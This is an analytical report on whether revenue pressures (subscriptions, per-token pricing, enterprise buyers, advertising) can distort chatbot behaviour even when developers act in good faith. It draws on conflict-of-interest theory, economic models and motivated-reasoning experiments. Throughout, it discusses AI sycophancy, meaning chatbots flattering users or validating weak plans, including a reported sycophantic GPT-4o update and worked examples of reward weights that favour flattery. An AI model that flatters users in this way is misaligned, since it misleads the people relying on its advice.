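# Whether commercial incentives can distort AI system behaviour even when developers act in good faith

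## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

How an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves affects how much money its developer gets. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell subscriptions and access to their models. Since February 2026 OpenAI has also sold advertising in ChatGPT. A company has a commercial incentive wherever its revenue, market share or funding depends on how its AI behaves. One question in AI governance is whether such incentives lead AI systems to behave in ways that serve users and the public less well.

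The claim is that a company's need for revenue can change how its AI behaves even when nobody at the company wants that change. Developers act in good faith when they sincerely want the system to serve its users and do not knowingly sacrifice that goal for money. A distortion is a difference between how the system behaves and how it would behave if only the interests of users and the public had shaped it. For example, a chatbot's behaviour is distorted if the need to keep customers leads the chatbot to praise a weak business plan without pointing out the weakness, even if nobody intended this.

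The claim is only that commercial incentives can distort an AI system's behaviour even when its developers act in good faith, so one well-documented case would establish it. It is much harder to determine how often such distortion happens and how large it is, because nobody has built the undistorted system for comparison.

### Conflict of interest

Medicine has debated for decades how money affects honest professionals, and its terms are useful here. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), Dennis Thompson of Harvard University defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, usually money, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's health. The secondary interest is normally legitimate, as with a doctor's need to earn a living, but it becomes a problem when it outweighs the patient's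 health in decisions about care.

On this definition, a conflict of interest exists even if nobody ever does anything wrong. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, calls a finding of conflict "a judgment about the situation" and not about the professional in it. Thompson's reason was practical. According to his 1993 article, as quoted in Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell's *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015), the rules assume only that outsiders can seldom tell whether money has swayed a doctor, not that it sways most doctors.

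*The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) rates the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how serious the harm would be. Undue influence is more likely when more money is at stake, the financial tie is longer and closer, and the person deciding has more discretion. The harm is more serious when the primary interest is more valuable and more people are affected, and less serious when independent reviewers can check the decision. AI developers score high on nearly all of these factors. Their revenue is billions of dollars a quarter, the tie is permanent, staff have wide discretion over what to train for, and more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week.

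The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a doctor accepts the patient's welfare as primary on entering the profession, while a software company has made no such vow. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. That is a looser duty than putting one interest first. Still, both companies tell the public they build their products for users, and good faith as defined above means they believe it.

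Critics of conflict-of-interest rules object that a financial tie doesn't prove bias, and that it would be better to look for bias directly. The National Academies' committee reports this objection in *Conflict of Interest*, the introduction to the same study, and answers that checking for bias afterwards is often impractical or comes too late. The objection is stronger for AI than for medicine, because a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, with and without a sponsor involved, and nobody can test a surgeon that way. The critics are also right on their main point, that a conflict of interest is not proof of bias. OpenAI's or Anthropic's accounts are enough to show that the company has a conflict, but they are no evidence that its models are distorted.

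### How a chatbot is trained and launched

Commercial incentives could affect a model's answers at several stages of its development. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next fragment well across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant.

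OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company further trained its base models at the time. The company first fine-tuned the base model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them.

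The weights on these signals matter as much as the signals. In the simplest scheme, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is a score and each w is its weight. In an invented example, a user asks about a business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for being liked, while the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on being liked, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 0.80 to 0.74. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.78 to 0.70. Training with the second set of weights will push the model towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users beyond what the facts or their interests support. A developer could cause this unintentionally by deciding, reasonably, that users' opinions deserved more weight.

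A candidate model then goes through tests. OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of questions and tasks), safety tests, and sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. It finally ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. People then weighed all the results and decided whether to launch. After launch, a company can still change a model's behaviour through the system prompt, the instructions it gives the model before the user's conversation begins.

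No revenue figure appears in OpenAI's list of signals and tests. A commercial measure can enter all the same:

- through the fine-tuning examples, if they mostly cover the work that paying customers want done;
- through a reward signal built on users' approval;
- through the choice of offline tests, if buyers compare products by their scores;
- through the A/B test, if the team counts return visits;
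- through the launch date, if a rival has just released something better;
- through the system prompt, if it tells the model to mention a product.

The A/B test deserves the most suspicion. It uses return visits, which are easy to count, as a proxy for benefit to the user, which is hard to count. Return visits are also a fair proxy for future revenue. A team that sees them rise cannot tell from the count alone whether it has increased benefit or revenue, and it has reason to be pleased either way. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model after users in an A/B test had seemed to like it.

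### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four lines of business: consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings, usage fees from developers who connect their own software to its models, and advertising. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's figure includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI's includes only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same article reports that about half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses and half from consumers.

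A company that sells subscriptions earns more when subscribers renew or free users upgrade. Within the plan's limits, a subscriber pays the same for ten questions as for a thousand, and each answer costs the company computing power, so extra use by subscribers adds to its costs. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The company would like to please the rest enough that they subscribe. Being useful does this, and being agreeable might too.

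Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per token, a small unit of text, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains. Longer answers and agents that take more steps therefore bring in more revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the same group of customers was spending about nine times as much as a year before. Growth that large is hard to achieve by padding, but the figure alone can't distinguish customers who found more uses for the model from customers whose tasks used more tokens than they needed. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, point out that many of these customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Competition therefore discourages padding, but only to the extent that customers can notice the waste.

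With enterprise contracts, the buyer and the user are often different people. When a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is the buyer and the person asking about overdraft fees is the user. Such contracts reward doing what the buyer wants, and a few buyers can account for a large share of a developer's revenue. Five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

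Advertising rewards companies for holding users' attention and, more directly, for prompting them to act. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* reports OpenAI as saying that most campaigns in ChatGPT pay by the click or aim at an outcome such as a purchase. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertising would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with advertising would also have to consider whether there is something to sell. The company argues that even separate, labelled advertisements would reward engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells no advertising and competes with a company that does, but that does not make its reasoning wrong.

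Advertising is still a modest part of OpenAI's revenue. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, reports finance chief Sarah Friar as saying that advertising reached a rate of $3 billion a year on a single day, Cyber Monday. Less than a month earlier, the rate had reached $2 billion. The company's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion.

Investors reward growth, and the pressure to grow is now severe. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter. By the end of November its annualised revenue was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, and it has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts*, finds that more than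 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, so it is expensive for the company to delay a launch, for example because a tester feels vaguely uneasy.

In December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company would steer by "time-discounted revenue" instead of weekly users. This measure counts future income for somewhat less than present income. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* quotes the memo, in which Brockman also asked staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission". The request is a good example of good faith, but staff can follow it only if they can tell which pressures those are, and the claim about honest companies is that their staff sometimes cannot.

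### Three explanations

Suppose an update makes a chatbot end every answer with an offer to continue. People use it more but don't get more done. This could have happened in three ways.

Managers may have deliberately launched the update for the revenue, knowing that users gained nothing. A record of what they knew would show this, such as messages or test results that they demonstrably read. The lack of such a record proves little because, as Thompson notes, outsiders can rarely establish motives and decision makers do not always know their own.

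The model's eager tone may have been a side effect of the training method. Raters preferred answers that sounded eager, and the model learned to produce them. A university laboratory with nothing to sell would have got the same result from the same ratings. The test is therefore to use the same training method without the commercial incentive. If the eager tone persists, revenue was not needed to produce it, and its appearance in a commercial product is not evidence for the claim about incentives.

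Or money may have swayed sincere people. The team saw return visits rise, heard a few testers call the offers tiresome, and honestly read this mixed evidence as good news. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, writing about scientists, warns that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than misconduct because the people it affects do not know that their conduct has changed. A test for this would instead keep the method and the evidence fixed and vary what the judges stand to gain. If people who profit from a launch see more merit in the same test results than people who do not, money is part of the explanation. The pattern of errors would also be evidence, because honest mistakes unaffected by incentives should cost the company money about as often as they earn it, and staff should fix both kinds equally fast. Even this sign is imperfect, since a training method can by itself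 skew errors in a profitable direction.

Real cases may combine these explanations. The training method can produce the eager offers, and the developer can then keep them in review because it hopes for revenue. In that case, it is useful to ask whether a developer that didn't need the money would have kept them. The explanation can also change over time. If staff come to understand that a behaviour harms users and keep it for the income, they are no longer acting in good faith, even if the behaviour began innocently.

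### What each kind of evidence can show

No undistorted version of an AI system exists for comparison, so every study uses a substitute, and different substitutes are unreliable in different ways. Similar caution applies in medical research, where the National Academies accept that statistical links between industry sponsorship and research results do not prove that the sponsorship caused those results.

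| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | That distortion without intent follows from stated assumptions | Whether real companies fit the assumptions |
| Experiments on people | That a payment shifts sincere judgement, because the experimenter decides who gets it | Whether engineers under review react as strongly as volunteers |
| Field studies of other industries | That trained professionals with real stakes show the same pattern | Cause, where nobody assigned the payments at random; whether the pattern extends to AI |
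| Experiments on users and models | What people reward, and what a model learns from those rewards | Why a company chose the rewards it did |
| Case reports | The order of events inside a company, including who objected and what managers decided | How common such events are; how candid a company is about itself |
| Observation of products | What systems on the market do, and whether it varies with how their makers earn money | Which difference between the companies explains it |

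## Theory: how incentives can shape a product without anyone intending the result

Economists and legal scholars have described several ways in which money can shape what an organisation produces without anyone intending the result. When these theories are applied to chatbots, their most important assumption is that users cannot reliably tell a good answer from a pleasing one. The main opposing theory, that markets punish distortion, depends on users being able to tell the difference.

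### Selection by profit and by metrics

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists do not need the usual textbook assumption that firms try to maximise profit. Managers facing uncertainty cannot know which choice will earn the most, but firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers' motives. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though no traveller planned it.

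Profitable practices also spread by imitation. When managers do not know why a rival succeeds, they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which may include harmful habits as well as useful ones. Chatbots across the industry could start ending their answers with an offer to continue simply because a popular one does.

Alchian's test of survival currently fits AI developers badly. OpenAI survives despite its losses because investors hoping for growth fund it, so for now investors decide which developers survive. Selection among large developers is also slow because there are so few of them. Selection among versions of a product within a company is much faster.

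Suppose a team has twenty candidate updates to a chatbot. They differ in usefulness, u, and flattery, f, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). Both make users return more often, so the return rate is u + f. But flattery does users some harm, so the benefit to them is u − 0.5f. The team sees only the return rate and launches the candidate with the highest one.

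The sum u + f has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's return rate therefore averages about 2.64. Usefulness and flattery contribute equally, so the winner averages 1.32 of each, and the average benefit to users is 1.32 − 0.66 = 0.66. If the team had been able to measure benefit and had picked the candidate with the most, the average benefit would have been about 2.09, with usefulness at 1.67 and flattery at −0.84.

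Flattery rose even though nobody on the team wanted it. The team is right that the update improved the product, since users are better off than they were without it. But users got only about a third of the available improvement, and the team's data does not show the shortfall. Testing more candidates makes the winner both more useful and more flattering, and the winner of a hundred scores 1.77 on both. If flattery were harmful enough that benefit was u − 2f, the original procedure would leave users worse off by 1.32.

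A university laboratory that judged its chatbot by return visits would get the same result, so the example does not by itself show that money is the cause. A commercial incentive can lead a company to choose return visits over a slower and more expensive measure of benefit, and may later make it slow to doubt a number that also predicts its revenue. In some products the metric is itself commercial. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents, points out that travel platforms run A/B tests on whether the traveller books. In such a test, a booking counts the same whether the message steered the traveller towards a poor match with a higher commission or found them a better match.

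### Effort moves to what a company measures

Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. The standard analysis, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), uses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores as its leading example. Critics feared that teachers would drill what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

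In the two-task version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that it cannot. The employer gains B(t₁, t₂), and the effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂). The employer observes only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ², and pays a wage of αx + β. Here β is a fixed salary and α is a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker puts effort into the measured task until one more unit costs as much as the bonus it earns. The other task earns no bonus, so the worker does it only until doing more would be unpleasant. The best bonus for the employer is then:

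α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task, and r is the worker's dislike of risk. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes tiring, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one makes the other harder. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. The numerator is the value of effort on the measured task minus the value of the effort that the bonus draws away from the unmeasured one.

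Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this effect can be. Suppose B₁ and C₂₂ are 1, C₁₂ is 0.5, and the measure has no error. If the unmeasured task is worth as much as the measured one, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more than that, the employer should penalise measured output.

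Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that an employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus when a measured and an unmeasured task draw on the same pool of attention and the work is worthless without the unmeasured one. This holds even if the worker does not mind risk. Any bonus would pull all the worker's attention to the measured task. On a fixed wage, the worker willingly does a certain amount of work and will divide it however the employer wants.

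In an AI company, usage and benchmark scores are easy to measure, while candour and good judgement about a user's long-term interests are hard. The worker in the economic model responds to pay knowingly, but an engineer who sincerely cares about users might not. The model describes reinforcement learning better than staff. Training pushes a chatbot towards whatever behaviour the reward signal scores highly, regardless of what the designers intended, so a team can neglect candour in its product without any member doing so knowingly.

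Managers can protect work they cannot measure by paying flat salaries or, as the 1991 model recommends, by giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from a narrow focus on performance pay to a view that firms use many instruments, including non-financial ones. But nobody can put the company itself on a flat salary. It is more like the fast-food franchisees in the 1991 article, who keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus on sales or profit.

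Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people use it to steer the thing it describes. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the pattern can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. For example, return visits to a chatbot may have been a good guide to its benefit before anyone tuned it to increase them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several forms of this failure, in all of which people use a metric so heavily that further optimisation does no good or does harm.

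An extension of the worked example shows such a failure. The team now repeats its test, building each time on the last winner, and the harm from flattery grows with the square of its accumulated total, so that benefit is U − 0.1F², where U and F are the totals so far. The return rate rises by about 2.64 with every launch. Benefit rises until around the fourth launch, then declines, and by the eighth has fallen below its starting point. If the team had checked its metric against users' welfare after the first launch, it would have found that both had risen.

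### Competition

A developer that suspected this could choose its updates by benefit instead. In the first version of the example, it would offer users a benefit of 2.09, while a rival that followed the return rate would offer 0.66. But its return rate would be only 0.84, against the rival's 2.64. If users choose between chatbots the way they choose whether to return, the careful developer loses them. Alchian stressed that a firm's survival depends on its position relative to its actual competitors, so having a good product in absolute terms does not help the careful developer.

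Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a dilemma of this kind among brands competing for chatbot recommendations. They tested skincare products on three commercial models and varied how many brands had rewritten their marketing text to make the models more likely to recommend them. When every brand used the same technique, each brand's gain on the study's payoff measure fell from 0.802 to 0.007. Brands that held back received no recommendations, however, so no brand had an incentive to stop alone. Because the experiment studied sellers rather than AI developers, it only illustrates the structure of the problem that developers may face when they compete for users.

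Managers at an AI company who knowingly copied a rival's harmful behaviour would not be acting in good faith. Competition is more likely to lead sincere managers to hurry a test, or to believe that users would be worse off if a less careful company won. That belief may be true, which makes it hard for them to notice when it has become an excuse.

### Dependence on a funder

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig has studied how money can divert institutions from their purpose without bribery, even though the people involved may have the best intentions. *Institutional Corruption Defined* (Lessig, 2013) compares such an institution to a compass whose needle still works but no longer points north because a magnet is held near it. The paper defines institutional corruption as a systemic and strategic influence, legal and perhaps even ethical by current standards, that makes an institution less effective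 by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve that purpose. This includes loss of public trust where the institution needs that trust.

Lessig's main case is American politics. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's report on a series of his lectures, elected officials mostly hear from the people who fund them and govern accordingly, with no exchange of favours. Lessig calls this "dependence corruption". Something similar could happen in an AI company that gets a large share of its revenue from a few business customers or from advertisers. Its staff would spend their days on those customers' problems and know them in detail, but would know the chatbot's users mainly as figures on a dashboard. They could make honest decisions that favoured the customers because they understood the customers better. If staff also tend to interpret doubtful evidence in their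 own favour, dependence gives them more opportunities to do so.

Lessig's definition covers only some commercial incentives. By "strategic", Lessig means that someone uses the influence to bring about the deviation. An advertiser who pressed for favourable answers would qualify, but millions of subscribers who happen to enjoy praise would not. The definition also requires an institution to have a purpose, but does not specify what that purpose is. Lessig presents this as a strength because it keeps the analysis separate from moral judgement. *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, a review of the field, objects that even supposedly neutral conceptions of corruption presuppose some normative standard. Whether a chatbot that maximises subscriptions is a success or a failure, for example, depends on whether the company exists to earn money or to help its users.

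### The case for market discipline

Many economists would reply that a company has strong reasons to keep its product honest. Suppose that an honest company earns a profit of π each quarter. By distorting its product it could earn an extra g each quarter, until customers find out and leave for good. The chance that they find out in any quarter is p, and the company values income next quarter at d times the same income now. Honesty then pays better whenever

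g < πpd / (1 − d)

With d at 0.95 and p at one half, the distortion would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than 9.5 times the honest profit. The argument is stronger when users can switch easily, and dissatisfied users of a chatbot can open a rival's website within seconds.

Nobody at the company has to make this calculation, since Alchian's argument applies to good outcomes for users as well as bad ones. If users notice flattery and dislike it, versions without it will win the A/B tests, and companies that launch those versions will grow, whatever their staff's motives. The worked example ended badly for users only because it assumed that flattery brings them back.

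Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested that assumption. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned them no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although that difference was only marginally significant. The ordinary chatbot reduced users' errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. The researchers then sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

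These results are evidence against a race towards ever more flattery, but they are less informative about how much chatbots already flatter. The ordinary chatbot was itself sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. If so, market pressure has raised flattery only to the level users enjoy, which may still be more than is good for them.

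### What advertising can pay for

A separate defence of advertising is that it pays for service some people would otherwise not get. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a single AI platform whose users differ in how much they value good answers. A user of type θ, between 0 and 1, gets utility θq(1 − δa) − T, where q is the quality of the service, a is the intensity of advertising, δ is the share of quality lost at full intensity, and T is the price.

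If the platform can only sell subscriptions, it offers nothing useful to anyone with θ below 1/2. A decent cheap plan would draw people away from the expensive one, and the platform would lose more from their switching than it gained. Advertising lowers this threshold if better answers also make advertisements more valuable. If λ is that extra value, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/2 − λ/(2(1 − δ)).

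In one of the paper's numerical cases, λ is 0.2 and δ is 0.6, so the threshold falls to a quarter. Applying the paper's formulas to that case shows that about 42% of people are better off than under subscriptions alone, a quarter get nothing useful either way, and a third are worse off. Even people who see no advertisements lose, because the mid-priced plans have become worse and the platform can charge more for the same ad-free service. Consumer surplus and platform profit combined always rise within the range that Ji and colleagues study, but consumer surplus alone can fall.

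In the model, limiting advertisements can also leave consumers better off than banning them. When δ is 0.9, a case where advertisements do more damage, total consumer surplus is about 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 under a ban, and 0.049 under a cap at 78% of maximum advertising intensity. A moderate cap protects the answers while leaving some of the revenue that pays for them.

Two assumptions limit what this model shows about honest companies. The platform is a monopoly, so competition plays no part in the result. More importantly, users know how much advertising degrades each plan and choose accordingly. The model therefore doesn't cover users who never learn that their chatbot recommended a slightly worse product.

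Other researchers have tried to design advertising that does not interfere with the answer. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) proposes an auction in which advertisers compete against unsponsored material for a place in the answer. Advertisers must meet a minimum bid, which rises with the relevance of the unsponsored material and falls with the relevance of the advertisement. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates advertisements from the answer more strictly. The model first writes its answer without advertisements, and the system then places labelled, pre-written advertisements between the passages.

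Either design could remove the most direct route from advertisers' money to the words of an answer, but both leave important decisions to the company. Han and Dai's auction assigns relevance-based weights to the unsponsored material and the advertisements that clear the minimum bid, and the platform decides how heavily to penalise departures from those weights. The separation in Xu and colleagues' system protects the answer only if the company does not also train the underlying model on clicks or return visits.

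### Services that buyers cannot judge

Market discipline depends on p, the chance that customers find out. Economists classify products by what buyers can learn about them (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Buyers can inspect clothes before they pay and judge wine once they drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after use.

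Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. A good outcome does not show that the work was needed. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones had nothing wrong with them, and a patient whose appendix was removed unnecessarily will also be fine afterwards. A bad outcome does not show that the expert made a mistake, either. A toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something, because a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

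Much of what people ask chatbots for is like this. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to confront a colleague will never learn how the alternative would have gone. The problem may be worse than that, because in Conlon and Schwardmann's data a more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. If a chatbot leaves users more confident but less accurate than the ordinary one would, their satisfaction is poor evidence that it is a good product. When p is 0.01 instead of one half, a distortion pays under the reputation formula once it raises profit by 19%.

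The literature on credence goods is mostly about fraud, in which the expert knows more than the customer. A dishonest mechanic who replaces a car's brake shoes knows that the old ones were fine. A developer acting in good faith, however, often does not know whether its chatbot's advice was good, because it sees only ratings and return visits. It therefore cannot correct the distortion simply by deciding to be honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a paper on online marketplaces for AI agents, similarly notes that reputation systems normally assume feedback is informative and linked to the truth, while a platform may see only noisy and biased complaints.

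Competition does not solve this either. *Asymmetric Information*, an economics textbook chapter, gives the hypothetical example of an insect repellent too weak to have any effect. Buyers pay for it because they believe it works. Rival producers undercut one another until none of them profits from the deception, but buyers are still paying for a worthless product. A distortion can therefore persist throughout an industry even after companies stop profiting from it.

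*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) examines the conditions under which the market deters fraud by experts. The same question applies to distortion in chatbots. The market should deter it when users soon learn how good an answer was, can trace the result to the chatbot, have a better rival to switch to, and are the ones whose choice brings in the revenue. Distortion should persist when the consequences appear late or never, when rival models have the same fault because their developers trained them in similar ways, or when a business pays for a chatbot that its customers have to use.

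A product can meet these conditions for one task but not for another. A programmer who asks a chatbot for code can run the code, so a company whose model writes faulty code will lose customers to one whose model does not. If the same programmer asks whether to leave a steady job and start a company, the chatbot's encouragement may be wrong without the programmer or the developer ever being able to tell.

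## Experiments on people: what a commission does to an honest opinion

The claim about honest companies depends on money being able to change what people believe as well as what they say. Psychologists call this process motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence for a conclusion they want more readily than evidence against it. It often leads to a self-serving bias, a tendency to judge what is true or fair in one's own favour, and neither involves dishonesty.

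Biased advice looks the same whether or not the adviser believes it. A financial adviser who recommends a fund that pays a commission may know the fund is poor, or may sincerely think it is the best one. Asking doesn't help, because both kinds of adviser will say the advice is honest. Experimenters have got around this problem in two ways, by varying when people learn what they stand to gain and by paying them for accurate private judgments.

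### Learning of the commission first

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether advice depends on when advisers learn of a commission. Each adviser recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned of the commission before reading about the investments, and others only after they had read about them and formed a view. Those who knew before reading recommended the investment with the commission more often.

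Advisers who learned of the commission before judging the investment could earn the same money by lying as those who learned of it afterwards, so if advisers were only lying, the timing should have made no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of advisers would recommend an investment if it paid no commission, 45% if they learned of a commission after judging it, and 60% if they learned of it before. Lying could explain the first rise of 15 points but not the second, which appears only among advisers who learned of the commission before forming an opinion. Some of the second rise might come from careless reading, since an adviser who already knows which answer pays has less reason to study the alternatives. Whether the cause is careless reading or a biased opinion, the client gets worse advice even though the adviser hasn't lied.

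Staff at an AI company are almost always in the same position as the advisers who heard about the commission first. Before they open the results of an A/B test, they already know that higher usage is good for the company.

Two of the same researchers, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2020), then tested whether people would protect themselves from this effect if they could. *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* reports experiments with more than 8,900 participants, including financial and legal professionals. About 30% preferred conditions that made it harder to distort their own beliefs, while more than 40% preferred conditions that made it easier, even when they had to give something up to get them. The researchers then randomly decided who got their preferred conditions. Among participants who wanted to limit their self-serving behaviour, it fell only for those who got the conditions they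 preferred.

The 40% who chose to look at the commission first are harder to classify. They may sincerely believe the advice they then give, but the choice that led to that belief was not entirely innocent. A company could do something similar by deciding which numbers its reviewers see first.

*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2026), a plan registered in April 2026, sets out a laboratory replication and extension of this work.

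### Two sides of one lawsuit

The timing method is older than the work on commissions. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used it to study why people go to court when settling would be cheaper for both sides. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each participant guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral person would consider fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The participant playing the driver started with $10, and each dollar stood for $10,000 of the claim. If they failed to agree, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied and each side lost $2.50 in legal fees.

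Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after they had read everything and made their guesses. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

Bluffing cannot easily explain this difference, because both groups had the same roles, money at stake and reasons to bluff once the bargaining began. They differed only in whether they knew their roles when they read the evidence. Autor points out that the timing of the roles no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for how differently the participants perceived the case. People apparently find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

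The replication record is mixed. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles from the start, and the way participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the difference. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful, which seems generous, although the result points the same way as the original. The 1995 fall in settlements from 94% to 72% is probably a poor guide to how strong the bias usually is.

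### Paying for the truth in private

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) first tested 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors were given five hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company under examination had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. On average, auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for auditors working for the investor (p = 0.037). The difference was modest, but these auditors had reason to be on their guard. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

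The auditors may still have been saying what they thought their client wanted to hear, without believing it. A second experiment tested this with 112 people recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a small company, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients, then privately gave the experimenter their own estimates of the company's value. An agent earned an extra $3 for an estimate within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. A partisan estimate helped nobody and could lose the agent the bonus. Even so, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

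The agents had just defended a figure in front of their clients, and may have repeated something close to it to avoid looking inconsistent. Moore and his co-authors accept that this is possible. The timing experiments avoid this weakness. In the lawsuit experiment, participants guessed the judge's award before they had argued for anything.

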